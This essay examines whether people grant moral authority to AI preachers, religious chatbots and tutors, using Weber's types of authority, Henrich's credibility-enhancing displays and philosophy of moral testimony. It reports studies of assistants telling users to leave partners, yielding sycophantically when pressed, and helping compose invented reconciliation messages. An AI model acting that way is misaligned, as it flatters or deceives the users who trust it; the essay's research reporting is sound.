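# Moral authority and deference when AI takes priestly, pastoral and teaching roles

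## Moral authority, deference and the roles AI now fills

A person has moral authority when others treat their word on right and wrong as a reason to believe or act, beyond any arguments they give. Clergy have long had this authority, and schoolteachers have some of it. Machines now do some of their work. A robot at a Kyoto temple delivers sermons, chatbots answer questions that believers once took to a priest or a religious scholar, and AI systems tutor children. Most of the chatbots run on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. Sociologists, philosophers, theologians and computer scientists have begun to ask whether people grant such machines moral authority, and what follows if they do.

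### Power, persuasion, expertise and authority

Moral authority is different from coercion, persuasion and expertise. Suppose a parishioner asks her priest whether to leave her marriage. If he threatens to shut her out of the congregation for leaving her husband, and she stays because of the threat, he has used coercive power. If he argues that her husband is likely to change, and the argument convinces her, he has persuaded her. If he explains what church law says about annulment and leaves the choice to her, he has exercised expertise. If he tells her to stay, and she stays because he said so, she has deferred to his moral authority.

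*Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025), a doctoral thesis on the authority of digital technology, draws on a long literature to distinguish authority from force and argument. Authority needs neither, but it relies partly on the possibility of both. A patient swallows the pills partly because she assumes the doctor could explain them, and a pupil obeys partly because the school could punish him. A teacher who has to punish or plead has lost authority over the class, at least for the moment.

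Expertise is closer to authority, since the parishioner can rarely check what the priest tells her about annulment and takes his word for it. Philosophers therefore separate being *an* authority on a subject from being *in* authority over people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), an entry on political authority, similarly distinguishes theoretical authorities, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, who give reasons to believe, from practical authorities, who give reasons to act. Moral advice tends to do both. "It would be wrong to leave" is a claim about marriage and, for a woman who hears it from her priest, also an instruction. Most theorists hold that the force of such an instruction comes from its source, not its content, so the same words from a neighbour would not bind her. The philosopher Joseph Raz adds that an authoritative directive displaces some of the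 reasons she would otherwise have weighed.

She responds with deference when she adopts a view or a course of action because the adviser endorses it, not because she understands the reasons for it.

People now also ask chatbots whether to leave a partner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. In one group of conversations, about romantic relationships, the assistant labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed decisions such as "you must leave", while users wrote things like "I trust you" and "tell me what to do". (The wording is illustrative, because the analysis paraphrased conversations to protect privacy.) A chatbot cannot shut anyone out of a congregation, so coercion is not a factor, but it can still persuade people by giving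 reasons at any length. If those reasons convince a woman to leave her husband, she has not deferred to the chatbot. Deference and persuasion look much the same from the outside, which makes deference to AI hard to measure.

### Authority granted and authority deserved

Perceived authority is the authority people grant an adviser, and deserved authority is what the adviser merits. An impostor who passes for a doctor can get patients to take his pills, so his authority, Weggemans observes, is "real in its effect", though he has no right to it. The sociologist Max Weber, whose types of authority (traditional, charismatic and legal-rational) still frame the subject, was concerned with perceived authority. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) quotes his view that every system of authority rests on a belief.

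Definitions of machine authority mostly follow Weber in basing authority on people's acceptance of it. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad 2026) defines "algorithmic religious authority" as the perceived legitimacy that people grant to computer systems producing religious guidance. Weggemans says a machine has digital authority when people accept its output as right out of trust and respect, or are willing to act as if they did. Under either definition, a machine could have authority without deserving it.

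Stone and Mittelstadt give three reasons to expect a gap between the two in automated systems: people seldom re-examine an institution that has become part of their daily routine, automation seems objective, and companies keep the workings of their systems secret. They are writing about systems that make decisions about people, such as those on bail or welfare. An advisory chatbot has less power over people, but it is just as routine and often just as closed. Stone and Mittelstadt also argue that competence alone does not give anyone the right to decide for others. For example, someone who would manage a friend's money better than the friend does has no right to manage it. Advice is a milder case because the friend can ignore it. It is a separate question when deferring to a good moral adviser is a mistake.

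People also grant authority based on signs that have little to do with merit. Weggemans describes Leonard Bickman's street experiments, published in 1974, in which pedestrians obeyed a research assistant in a police-style uniform far more readily than the same assistant in casual clothes or dressed as a milkman. Robes, pulpits and titles can have the same effect, and software makers can borrow some of them. One product in Ahmad's survey is called SheikhGPT and is presented as a virtual scholar, with very little information about its sources.

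Researchers can measure how much authority people grant a machine by asking how much they trust it or by observing what they do after hearing its advice. These two measures, stated trust and deference in action, may disagree. A study described in Scientific American collected both a rating and an action from visitors leaving Kōdaiji, the Kyoto temple with the robot preacher. The visitors rated the robot less credible than the temple's monks. Of those who had watched it, 68 percent gave money to the temple, compared with 80 percent of those who had not. The ratings and donations are consistent, but the visitors had chosen whether to watch, and giving to a temple is very different from changing one's life on a robot's advice.

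People can also defer to AI while saying they don't trust it. In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Some of them might well have said in a survey that they do not trust AI in personal matters.

### What clergy and teachers do

According to O*NET OnLine, an American database of occupations, clergy pray, prepare and deliver sermons, read from sacred texts, lead services, administer rites, counsel people about spiritual or emotional needs, and instruct converts. These tasks fall roughly into ritual, preaching, counsel and instruction. Schoolteachers also instruct, and they do a good deal of the counselling. Beyond these tasks, both clergy and teachers set an example by how they live in view of others.

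Machines handle instruction and preaching most easily, because both consist largely of words. A catechism, for instance, summarizes doctrine in questions and answers, which is already the form of a chatbot exchange. Counsel also consists partly of words, and a chatbot offers it at any hour, but no one answers for the advice. In Islamic ethics, Ahmad notes, a scholar who issues a ruling is accountable for it before the community and before God. When software issues the ruling, developers, institutions and the people who chose the data share responsibility, each bearing only a small part.

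A robot can chant a sutra or recite the words of a baptism, but whether the rite counts depends on what the tradition requires of whoever performs it. The Catholic Church, for example, accepts a baptism from any person with the right intention, even someone unbaptised.

Setting an example is the hardest part of a religious teacher's role to hand over to a machine. A machine cannot go hungry in a fast or give up marriage. Such sacrifices, which psychologists call credibility-enhancing displays, are one way religious teachers show that they believe what they teach. The Kyoto temple included this problem in the script for its robot, Mindar. Baffelli (2021), in *The Android and the Fax*, attended the sermon and quotes lines in which Mindar tells its listeners that it is not a being "that suffers distress" and can never have their sympathetic heart. Other lines present this as an advantage, because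 an android has no attachments and so is closer to Buddhahood.

### How a chatbot comes to speak as a cleric

A persona chatbot is a chatbot instructed to speak as a particular figure, such as a priest, a guru or Jesus. Its makers often build it on another company's general language model. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), a paper on an AI-generated scripture, explains that the core component of such a model predicts the next word from the words before it. The model produces whole passages by repeating this step. Developers train the model on encyclopedias, news, novels, chat logs and much else from the internet.

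Further training, called fine-tuning, turns this text predictor into a model whose default character is a helpful assistant. In a common method that Sharma and colleagues outline, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its scores to reward the first. This method can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

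The maker adds the clerical role only at the next stage, by writing an instruction that specifies whom the model should speak as and in what manner. The model receives this instruction before the user's question. Some makers also add retrieval, in which software searches a fixed collection of texts for passages relevant to the question and passes them to the model. Kyoto University's *Development of Christian AI* (2026) describes one such system, the Protestant Catechism-Bot. It picks the most relevant passage from the New Testament, Martin Luther's Small Catechism or the Westminster Shorter Catechism, and OpenAI's ChatGPT then writes an interpretation. A user may therefore read a genuine passage from Luther followed by an interpretation that no theologian has seen. The university warns that these interpretations may contain hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false.

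*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) measures how much the added layer contributes in Ansari, an Islamic assistant that adds instructions and retrieval to Google's general model Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers wrote 140 everyday dilemmas and had two other AI models grade the counsel from −1 (harmful company) to +1 (counsel in the manner of the Prophet). The bare model scored −0.26 and Ansari +0.48. When the researchers told the bare model that the user was a practising Muslim and gave it a one-page guide to good companionship, it scored +0.70, slightly above Ansari with the same help. These results suggest that a page of text can make a secular assistant counsel like a religious adviser, but scholars have not yet reviewed the dilemmas or the grading, so the scores show only how well the counsel fits one rubric.

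The religious persona did not reduce the general model's sycophancy. When users pressed their point, Ansari's score fell by 0.60 and the bare model's by 0.59. Kadous and Olsen then added a further instruction to hold to sound counsel, which removed most of the drop. Retrieval can also go wrong when the text is authentic. One user wanted to reconcile two brothers by inventing kind words that neither had said. Ansari found a real teaching that permits a well-meant untruth to make peace, praised the plan and composed the messages, which the graders counted as harmful.

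A robot that delivers a recorded sermon differs from one that generates its own replies. Mindar's performance lasts about 25 minutes, and Baffelli describes it as "prerecorded and staged", including the questions a projected audience asks the robot. Every visitor hears the same words, which the temple endorses. A newer Kyoto robot, the Buddharoid, contains a chatbot built on ChatGPT. The Associated Press of Pakistan's *Kyoto University develops AI monk robot equipped with Buddhist scriptures* reports that the robot gave a professor advice about his personal relationships at its unveiling. Nobody had approved that answer beforehand. People who find Mindar unconvincing as a preacher may still follow a chatbot that responds to their own troubles, so results from one kind of machine do not necessarily apply to the other.

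### Two risks, and what the evidence can show

Deference is undue when it exceeds what the adviser's reliability warrants or replaces judgment that a person ought to exercise. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) cites work suggesting that people who delegate a judgment to a machine feel less responsible for it, even when the machine only advises. Sharma and colleagues add that deference is not harmful in itself, since children properly defer to their parents.

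Value homogenization is a decline in the variety of a population's moral or religious views, here caused by reliance on similar AI advisers. Ahmad describes how it could happen in Islamic law, where scholars regard principled disagreement between schools as normal and often productive. A chatbot built to give one fluent answer makes a single position look like the consensus, and the user never learns of the others. The market may also counter homogenization, since Sunni and Shia communities already have their own chatbots. These could preserve the differences between the communities while deepening the divide.

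Either risk can occur without the other. If millions of people each defer reasonably to the same reliable adviser, their views might still become less varied. A lonely man might surrender his judgment to an eccentric guru chatbot without reducing the variety of views in his country.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | That institutions install machines and people use them | Whether users take the machine's word on anything |
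| Experiments | Whether a machine source changes ratings, gifts or choices | Whether the effect lasts beyond a short, arranged encounter |
| Surveys and interviews | What people say they trust, and why | What they do with the advice |
| Conversation logs | What people ask for and how they reply | What they do afterwards, unless they return to report it |
| Tests of model output | What advice models produce, and how similar it is | Whether anyone adopts it |
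| Religious and company rules | Which uses an institution permits or fears | Whether anyone keeps the rules |

Conversation logs come closest to showing deference as it happens, but they give an incomplete picture. Sharma and colleagues found severe delegation of moral judgment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder problems were far more common where the subject was personal. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers found signs that a distortion had actually occurred in only 0.048 percent of all conversations for beliefs and 0.018 percent for actions, though they think the true rates are probably higher. They detected no case in which a user recognised a borrowed moral judgment as false to his or her own values, but they warn that such a recognition might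 come years later or never be mentioned in a chat.

Output tests have the opposite limit. For *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026), researchers asked models about converting from one religion to another, then reversed the pair. They found that the models were consistently more positive about conversion in some directions than in others. The researchers decline to call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and in what converts must do. They also removed user profiles and chat history, so the test captures a model's default answer to a stranger. The study has no evidence on whether anyone has changed religion after reading such an answer.

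## Weber's theory of authority applied to machine clergy and teachers

Max Weber thought authority existed only so far as people acted on it. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English translation of the opening part of *Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defined authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. He defined power more broadly, as the probability that someone will get his way despite resistance, by whatever means. For Weber, people obey when they act as though the command itself were their reason for acting, whatever they privately think of its content.

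Under this definition, authority comes in degrees and holds over particular people on particular subjects. A rabbi may have great authority over his congregation on dietary law and none on their investments. The definition also suggests a way to measure a machine's authority. Suppose three groups of 100 parishioners receive an identically worded instruction, and 60 follow it when it comes from their priest, 45 when it comes from a church chatbot, and 40 when it comes from an unsigned leaflet. About 20 of the 60 would then have followed it because it came from the priest, and about 5 of the 45 because it came from the chatbot.

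People obey out of habit, affection, ideals and self-interest. Weber thought that these motives, even combined, could not reliably support a system of authority, and that rulers therefore also cultivate a belief in their legitimacy, or right to command. Some subjects only pretend to believe, and others submit because they are helpless. Weber sorted authority by the kind of right that rulers claim and subjects treat as valid.

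### Three types of authority and the priest's office

Traditional authority rests on the belief that long custom is sacred. Villagers take a quarrel to the elder because villagers always have, and they owe him personal loyalty within the limits that custom sets. Under legal-rational authority, people obey impersonal rules and obey officials only within the bounds of their posts. A pupil must do the homework her mathematics teacher sets, but she need not let him choose her friends. Under charismatic authority, followers devote themselves to a person they believe has exceptional holiness, heroism or other gifts. Weber took the word charisma, "the gift of grace", from early Christianity.

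Weber expected real cases to mix the types of authority. A parish priest may hold an ancient office, have a lawful appointment from his bishop and seem saintly to his parishioners. He wrote less about teachers, but he observed that the authority of parents and schools extends to forming the character of the young.

Charismatic authority is the least stable of Weber's types because followers need proof of it. They look for a sign, originally a miracle, and a leader who fails for long to benefit them will probably lose his authority. Even Chinese emperors, who inherited their charisma, had to do public penance after a drought or a defeat. The leader's death creates another problem, since disciples who have built their lives around the movement want it to continue. Weber listed several ways movements find a successor. Tibetan Buddhists search for a child with the signs of a new Dalai Lama, some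 leaders name their own heirs, and other groups draw lots or follow a bloodline. He called this change from a personal following to a lasting institution the routinization of charisma.

Another solution is to pass charisma on by ritual, through anointing, consecration or the laying on of hands. This creates charisma of office, an exceptional standing that belongs to the post, whatever the priest's personal qualities. Christians have disputed this idea for centuries. The Donatists of Roman North Africa refused sacraments from clergy who had betrayed the faith under persecution, and Weber noted that the Quakers called a preacher who had only his office a "hireling".

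The contrast between priest and prophet follows from the same distinction. A prophet claims a personal call and announces new obligations, while a priest serves an existing tradition. The priest's authority "rests in his office rather than in his person", according to Kenyon College's *The Priest and the Prophet (Max Weber)*. He also has an organization behind him that can grant or deny spiritual benefits such as absolution. Weber called the use of this power hierocratic coercion and defined a church partly by its claim to be the only body entitled to use such coercion.

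### What a machine could borrow

Most religious chatbots resemble Weber's priest more than his prophet. The Protestant Catechism-Bot, for example, picks passages from settled texts and adds an interpretation. A chatbot that speaks as Jesus uses a prophet's name, but its makers have not received a call and its model learned from existing writing. The guru is an intermediate case, whom Weber classed as a teacher of transmitted knowledge with no revelation of his own. Yet Hindu sacred law gave the guru a stronger claim to a disciple's obedience than the parents had, so a guru chatbot imitates a role that is owed unusually strong deference.

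| Type | What grounds obedience | How a human cleric or teacher has it | How a machine might borrow or lack it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional authority | Belief that long custom is sacred | A priest holds a position that his community has respected for generations | It can recite old texts in an old temple, but it has no customary position of its own | People follow it more readily in an old religious setting, and more as its use becomes customary |
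| Charismatic authority | Devotion to someone with apparently exceptional gifts | A prophet performs signs; a teacher inspires pupils by example | Its knowledge can seem superhuman, but it cannot risk anything for a mission | Users credit it with special insight, accept new demands from it and leave after repeated failures |
| Legal-rational authority | Belief in rules and in the rights they give an office-holder | A certified teacher sets and marks work; a church judge rules on an annulment | A school or church can assign it a task, but it cannot answer for its mistakes | People follow it within that task and stop when the institution withdraws approval |
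| Charisma of office | Belief that a rite has given the office-holder sacred standing | An ordained priest keeps his powers whatever his character | A temple can hold a ceremony for it, if the tradition accepts that a rite can work on a machine | The same machine carries more weight after the ceremony, mainly with people who accept the rite |

Under charisma of office, a priest's powers depend on a valid rite rather than on his personal qualities. A machine's lack of personal qualities should therefore not matter, but each tradition decides who or what can undergo the rite. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) reports that a Catholic website launched an AI "priest", which lost its clerical title within two days because of public backlash. A robot named Gabi has taken Buddhist vows, so researchers could in principle study whether a ceremony changes how believers treat a machine.

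Traditional authority is harder to study because custom takes years to form. A robot preacher is a novelty to a first-time visitor, even in an old building, so a half-hour experiment cannot show how people would treat the robot if their grandparents had prayed in front of it.

### Where the theory fits badly

Weber wrote about commands, but chatbots mostly give advice. He excluded from authority influence that comes from "skill in sport or in discussion", so a chatbot that persuades a user with good arguments would have influence over her but no authority. Yet Weber said that the transition from influence to authority is gradual, and some chatbot advice reads like an order, as when Claude told users that they must leave a partner.

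The same difficulty arises with human clergy. A confessor gives a command when he sets a penance. A minister who suggests that a grieving widow visit her sister gives no command, but it would be odd to conclude that he has no moral authority over her. The broader definition of moral authority covers both cases because it does not require a command. It also keeps the useful part of Weber's test, asking whether the source adds weight beyond the reasons given.

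A second difference is that a chatbot cannot impose religious sanctions, such as refusing someone communion. Father Radek Rakowski, a priest in Poland, has come closer than most to giving software some control over religious benefits. Parishioners use an app to unlock his small chapel outside the hours of Mass, and an AI guide inside recites prayers and answers questions. The priest and his parish still decide who may enter. The company that runs a chatbot can suspend a user's account, but the user can find similar answers elsewhere.

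An AI tutor may be able to impose sanctions that a religious chatbot cannot. If its marks count towards a pupil's final grade, the pupil has a good reason to give the answers it rewards, so we can learn little from her compliance about whether she takes its word on right and wrong.

It is also unclear whose authority people accept when they follow a machine. Gladden points out in a 2014 conference paper, *The Social Robot as 'Charismatic Leader'*, that people already obey traffic lights and the recorded voice that tells them to stand clear of the subway doors. They obey because these devices extend the power of the people who installed them. In Weber's terms, the device resembles a member of a ruler's staff. An Episcopalian who follows a church chatbot's advice on a funeral may be deferring to her church, while someone who asks a general assistant the same question may be relying on its maker's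 reputation. Researchers could separate these explanations by attributing the same answer to different organizations.

### Authority from apparent objectivity

Some scholars think computers need their own type of authority. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) compares the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo with content moderation by technology companies, and proposes "rational-technical authority", in which people accept a system's output because it comes from statistical optimization and appears objective. The paper adds an "agentic-technical" type for AI agents that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, so that responsibility is spread across people and machines. A religious example would be an agent that decided which families received a parish's charity, which would come closer to commanding than a chatbot does.

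Apparent objectivity differs from Weber's legal-rational authority. For Weber, an official may command because valid rules gave him the post. A language model has no post, and users who trust its neutrality are trusting a method. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, blurs this difference by describing Weber's rational type as government that solves social problems, whereas Weber based it on the legality of rules. Engel also provides political scientists' distinction between input and output legitimacy, which fits this case better. A government has input legitimacy when the people have given it its powers, and output legitimacy when it solves their problems. By analogy, ordination gives a priest input legitimacy, while a chatbot could earn only output legitimacy, by helping its users.

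Engel and fellow researchers compared the two in a laboratory. Participants did a tedious task for a fixed income and paid 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organizations on a list of ten. They could pay for a say in which organization benefited, and they paid more for a larger say. Most also expected, correctly, that other people would choose organizations that they, the participants, found acceptable. The researchers concluded that participants were mainly paying to get the outcome they wanted, although paying more for a larger say looks like support for input legitimacy.

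If believers think the same way, they value a priest's ordination mainly as a guarantee of good guidance, and many would accept good guidance from a chatbot instead. The analogy is weakest for sacraments, because for a Catholic who believes that only a priest can absolve her, the priest's ordination is part of the outcome.

The best evidence that people can prefer a procedure to an institution comes from outside religion. For *Algorithmic Authority*, Lustig (2015) interviewed and surveyed users of Bitcoin, a digital currency that software manages without a bank. They preferred the authority of algorithms to that of governments and banks, which they considered untrustworthy, but they thought human judgment had to supplement the software. Lustig argues that an algorithm must appear objective and fully automatic to keep this kind of authority, even though developers often intervene in how such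 systems work. Unlike most people who consult a chatbot about their marriage, Bitcoin users often understand the code. Still, the finding suggests that distrust of clergy or schools could push people towards machines even if the machines have not proved reliable.

Language models may seem less objective when their answers are compared, but a user who consults only one model won't see where they disagree. Engel reports a test of four models on versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge, Claude was very hesitant and the other three were quite willing.

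### Robots as charismatic leaders

Gladden argues that people will come to obey robots out of admiration and attachment. Psychologists call this kind of influence referent power, and Gladden links it to Weber's charisma. He describes three kinds of robot leader. The Saint-Martyr attracts followers by its moral superiority, often by sacrificing itself for humans. The Superintelligence attracts them by knowledge so vast that they find it intoxicating, apart from its usefulness. The Seducer attracts them by romantic or sexual appeal.

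His examples come largely from fiction. The intelligent starships in Iain Banks's Culture novels guide a society of humans who are drawn to their vast knowledge, and the robot Maria in *Metropolis* incites workers to a disastrous revolt. Stories about machines that people can imagine obeying are weak evidence of what people will obey. The Saint-Martyr also raises a problem that the stories tend to avoid, which is that a machine gives up very little when it is destroyed if its makers can restore it from a copy.

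Weber's account of charisma leaves room for machines, because he held that charisma depends entirely on how followers regard the leader. He counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as a probable example while allowing that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler. If a charismatic leader need not be sincere, a machine that believes nothing could qualify. Machines fit less well with his description of charisma as hostile to routine and to steady income, since chatbots are available every day and are often sold by monthly subscription.

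Gladden's most useful claim is about how obedience begins. He expects it to grow through many small acts, each insignificant, until people discover that they are already obeying, rather than through a deliberate choice among robot leaders. He follows the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that people often trust technology without ever deciding to. A person might ask a chatbot how to word an apology, then whether to apologize, and some months later whether to forgive. If Gladden is right, surveys will miss much of this deference because people cannot report what they have not noticed.

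### The machine or the clergy behind it

Scholars of religion disagree about whether machines will take authority away from clergy. Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University raises the possibility in the Social Science Research Council's *Technology as a Challenge to Authority* (2025). In her account, oral societies relied on elders and priests to keep the truth, literate societies relied on texts, and information societies rely on computers. The internet had already changed what made a religious figure authoritative. In earlier research, Tsuria and Heidi Campbell, another scholar of digital religion, found that many rabbis had begun to judge their own authority by the number of questions they answered online. Tsuria now asks whether AI will create "an authority that lies within the machine", with users treating it as an elder or priest while knowing little about how it reaches its answers. She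 does not measure how many users treat it this way.

Pauline Hope Cheong of Arizona State University argues in a 2023 article for The Conversation, *AI won't be replacing your priest, minister, rabbi or imam*, that clergy keep control of the machines. They approve them, as the head priest of Kōdaiji did when he named the robot Mindar after the goddess of mercy. They also direct what the machines do. Robots at the Grand Mosque in Mecca, for example, answer questions about ritual in 11 languages and can connect visitors to Islamic scholars by video. Finally, clergy help write ethical guidelines for the technology. Cheong thinks that sending questions back to scholars strengthens the clergy's credibility.

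Cheong calls this pattern "bounded religious automation" and describes it in more detail in the Social Science Research Council's *(Re)membering Artificial Intelligence*. When she visited Xian'er, a robot monk at a temple in Beijing, nuns and volunteers had to set it up, watch its battery and rephrase her questions until it could respond. When it couldn't, it gave a stock reply that it needed to check with its master. Cathy, an Episcopal chatbot, draws first on more than 1,000 pages of church material. It often suggests that people who want advice speak to a priest or counsellor, so in Weber's terms both machines are junior staff.

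Cheong's cases support her conclusion partly because temples and churches sponsored all the machines she studied, so naturally clergy direct them. No bishop oversees a general assistant, and a company can sell a Jesus chatbot without asking any church. Her account probably describes machines inside religious institutions well, but Tsuria's question applies more strongly to chatbots outside them. Even inside these institutions, clergy have less control than the design suggests if most users of a chatbot like Cathy never call the priest it recommends.

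### Sacrifice as evidence of belief

The experiments on robot preachers start from a different theory, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 to explain how people decide whom to believe. People learn most of what they know from others, and anyone can easily say something they don't believe, so a learner who believed every speaker would be easy to exploit. Learners therefore watch for acts that would make little sense if the speaker did not believe what he was saying. Someone who recommends an unfamiliar mushroom is more convincing after eating one, because he has little reason to avoid it if he thinks it is safe, but it could seriously harm him if he is lying.

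Henrich called such acts credibility-enhancing displays. They matter especially in religion, because a listener cannot check whether there is a heaven. Fasting, celibacy and large gifts to the poor are sacrifices that a doubter would be unlikely to make, so they suggest that the teacher is sincere. Consistent with the theory, later research found that people are more likely to keep a faith into adulthood if the adults who raised them fasted, went to services and gave money to their religious community.

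Jackson, Yam and colleagues applied theories of this kind to machines in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. According to PsyPost's *Remarkable study examines the impact of real life robot preachers*, they reasoned that people see robots as lacking minds, conclude that robots cannot believe in the supernatural, and so find no commitment behind the sermon. A robot may convey the content of a religion well but still fail to make it credible. The researchers tested this in temples and in an experiment with AI-written sermons.

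In this argument, a machine faces two separate obstacles. It seems to have no beliefs to display, and it has nothing to lose by displaying them. A more lifelike machine might convince some people that it has beliefs and still have nothing to lose. An institution might also make the sacrifice on the machine's behalf. Mindar cost about $1 million, which could suggest that the temple takes its message seriously. But the temple also wanted to attract public interest, which would have been a reason to spend the money even if it had little faith.

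Henrich's theory explains why people come to hold a belief, while Weber's explains why they obey. A monk who doubts that a fast does any good can still keep it because his abbot orders it. The theories differ most clearly over office. For Weber, ordination can preserve a priest's authority even if he is lazy and comfortable. Henrich's theory implies that such a priest will win few converts. Both could be true of the same priest, whose parishioners might accept communion from him but ignore his sermons. They might likewise accept routine instruction from an endorsed machine but find its preaching unconvincing.

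Weber and Henrich also differ over what counts as proof. Weber's charismatic leader can prove himself by success, so a chatbot that repeatedly helped people might gain a following. In Henrich's theory, success does not show that an adviser is committed to anything. But the theory does not require commitment for every kind of advice. A woman who follows a chatbot's suggestion for making peace with her sister can see whether it works, much as a pupil can check an AI tutor's algebra, but she cannot check a sermon about the afterlife this way.

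Oracles pose a problem for any claim that authority requires a sincere speaker. Weber mentions groups that chose leaders by drawing lots, and the tradition that an oracle chose Saul as king of Israel. Lots cannot fast or believe anything, yet people accepted the result because they thought a god had determined it. A chatbot could acquire similar standing if users came to think that God, or some impersonal truth, spoke through it. Zheng notes that Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle.

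### Predictions that evidence can test

Zheng describes how religious institutions resist AI and robot preachers appear to weaken commitment, yet people ask chatbots moral questions and confess their failings to them. A theory of machine authority has to explain both the resistance and the deference. Each account explains part of this pattern and makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

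1. If charisma of office extends to machines, the same answer from the same machine will carry more weight after a recognized religious body has installed it. The difference should be greatest among believers whose tradition ties sacred power to ritual.

2. If costly displays are what make a teacher credible, a machine will persuade less than a committed human on matters that listeners cannot check, even with a temple's approval. The gap should narrow when the human preacher shows no commitment either, and it should be small for practical advice.

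3. If the main obstacle is that machines seem mindless, people who credit a machine with thoughts and feelings will find it nearly as credible as a human. If the obstacle is that it has nothing to lose, they will still prefer the human.

4. If people defer because machines seem objective, they will defer less after learning that a company shaped the answers, or after seeing several models disagree. People who distrust clergy should also be more willing than others to follow a machine.

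5. If a chatbot's authority is charismatic, its users will credit it with special insight and then abandon it after a run of failures. A priest whose authority comes from his office should survive similar failures better.

6. If Cheong is right, people who use a church's chatbot will act on its referrals and side with the priest when the two disagree. If authority has moved into the machine, they will skip the referral and side with the chatbot.

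7. If obedience grows unnoticed, as Gladden expects, long-term users will follow a chatbot's advice more often than new users do, and more often than they themselves report.

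## When deferring to a moral adviser is a mistake

Tests of these predictions could show when people defer to machines, but not when deferring is a mistake. Philosophers have long debated when an adviser is reliable enough to follow and which judgments people should make for themselves, mostly with friends and human experts in mind.

### Why moral testimony seems odd

In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast episode by Pierson and Gibert, the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath contrasts cases like the following. A man who is driving turns left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, tells him to. He also becomes a vegetarian because she tells him that eating meat is immoral, although it still seems fine to him. When friends ask why, he answers that his wife said it was wrong. Nobody finds the driving strange, but the vegetarianism gives people pause.

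McGrath calls the husband's vegetarianism pure moral deference, because he knows as much about farming as his wife does and relies only on her moral judgment. Deference is impure when the adviser knows more of the relevant facts. For example, a student who accepts a history professor's view of which Nazi was the worst is relying on the professor's knowledge of what each man did.

Believers' questions often mix factual and moral matters. A Muslim who asks a scholar whether he may take a pill with a gelatine coating may need to know where the gelatine comes from and what jurists have ruled about it. If he already accepts Islamic law, he consults the scholar much as he would a lawyer. A woman who tells a priest everything about her marriage and then asks whether leaving would be wrong comes closer to pure moral deference.

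McGrath doubts that the oddness of moral deference comes from there being no moral facts for anyone to be an expert on, since people argue over abortion as if there were a right answer, whether or not moral facts exist. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, adds that someone who thought there was no moral knowledge ought to stop making moral judgments. But people who refuse moral testimony usually insist on making up their own minds.

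### Knowing and understanding

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks they have a good reason to insist. Testimony can pass on moral knowledge, but it rarely passes on moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. Suppose a father believes he should not read his daughter's diary because it would betray her trust. To understand why it is wrong, he must be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in his own words. He must also be able to conclude from the betrayal of trust that reading the diary is wrong, and to name the betrayal as the reason when given only the conclusion. Finally, he must be able to do both in a similar case, such as reading the messages on her phone.

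A father who knows only from his priest that he shouldn't read his child's diary may still look through the child's phone, because he doesn't understand why the diary is off limits. Hills also thinks that understanding affects how much credit a person deserves. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because someone told him to, he isn't acting for the reasons that make it right, so his action lacks moral worth. Hills thinks a virtuous person responds to those reasons directly and tends to discuss moral problems with others instead of taking their verdict on trust.

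Hills's argument is about moral verdicts given without reasons. Chatbots usually give reasons, so their users have a chance to understand the verdict, unlike a monk whose abbot doesn't explain himself. But reading an explanation is only a start, because on Hills's view moral understanding is like a practical skill, which people acquire by practice.

Robert Howell argues that the problem with moral deference lies in the character of the person who defers. In a 2014 paper, he imagines Google Morals, a service that answers moral questions on request. As Hills summarizes his view, someone who learns from testimony that he should help the needy may feel no concern for them, and the belief may have little connection to his other beliefs. Hills replies that beliefs based on intuition can be just as isolated, and that a true belief taken on trust could be a first step towards virtue.

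### The case for relying on others

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that the standard examples of mistaken moral deference are misleading. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should save the child, since doing so would ruin his new suit. Sliwa thinks we are disturbed that Sam needed to ask, not that he believed the answer. Taking a friend's word on the ethics of eating meat seems wrong because the question is too controversial for anyone to count as a reliable source. In other cases, people who ask for a verdict seem to be avoiding responsibility.

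Ordinary advice is different. Sliwa describes an engaged couple who ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more wedding money from the richer set of parents. They may know exactly how the parents would react, but because they want the money, they do not trust their own sense of fairness. People also defer to advisers with more practice. Sliwa compares recognizing unfairness to reading X-rays, a skill doctors learn by looking at many of them. Hills describes a similar case from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter is committed to opposing sexism but often fails to recognize it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he cannot see why.

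In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimize the risk of acting wrongly, so deferring to someone with better judgment can be admirable and sometimes required. The 2013 philosophy blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* accepts that testimony gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that people would understand more by ignoring reliable testimony.

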